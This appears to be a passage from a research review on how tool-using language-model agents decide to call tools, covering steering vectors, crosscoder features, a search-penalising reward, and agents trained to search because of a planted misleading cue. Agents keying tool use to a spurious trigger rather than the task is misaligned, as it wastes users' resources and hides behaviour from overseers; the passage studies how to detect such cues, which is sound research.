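A correct answer with two unnecessary searches therefore earns nothing. After training with this reward, the agents searched on at most 0.3% of the maths problems, with or without the cue, and their accuracy did not fall overall. The judge only has to decide whether the question calls for the tool, so nobody has to tell it which cue is misleading. But the published results for this reward cover only maths problems, where the agent should never search, so they don't show whether it still searches when a factual question requires it.

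### Simplifying an agent's decision to use a tool

Several studies from 2026 have looked inside language models for what controls tool use. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) simplified the inputs by finding pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. The model might call a tool if the request said "write" but answer in text if it said "discuss". The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of request gave a vector that controlled the decision. Adding the vector in one layer of Qwen3-8B made the model call a tool for every held-out request that it would otherwise have answered in text, and subtracting it stopped every call for requests that normally led to one. The vector was less reliable in long customer-service conversations, where subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls.

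This gives a simple way to control the decision, but not a simplified version of the process behind it. Gong and colleagues searched for circuits and found that accurately reproducing the model's behaviour required computation spread across many components. The verb is also a reasonable sign of what the user wants, so the study doesn't show that such methods can expose a misleading cue.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning for tool use. It uses a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes both models with one set of features. In a test with 40 prompts, amplifying a single feature raised the share of responses that named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. But merely replacing the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised this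 share from 19% to 50.1% on average. Like the LunarLander tree that outscored its teacher, the simplified version evidently behaves differently from the original.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to study models that call tools too often, and traces part of the problem to a general bias towards calling, which is different from responding to a particular cue. No one seems to have published a study yet that simplifies a language-model agent to find a false cue that researchers planted.

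### What a simplified agent would have to show

Such a study could use agents like those of Yang and colleagues, because they are already known to rely on the cues. The analyst should simplify an agent without knowing which cue it saw. The result would have to let the analyst distinguish the cue from the factual questions that came with it, and fidelity on the training questions can't establish that it does.

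The simplified agent should also match the original's behavior when the cue and the need for the tool don't coincide. It should search far more often on GSM8K problems with the web index label than on those without it, as the original did (40.1% against 0.9%). Removing the corresponding feature from the original agent should then eliminate most of this difference without affecting its searches on factual questions.

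The method must also avoid false alarms. The agents trained with the answer tags at 80% and 70% saw the same instruction, but only the 80% agent learned to search because of it. A method that reports the instruction as a reason for searching in both agents would only be detecting that the instruction appears in the text. Most of the tools made this mistake in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.
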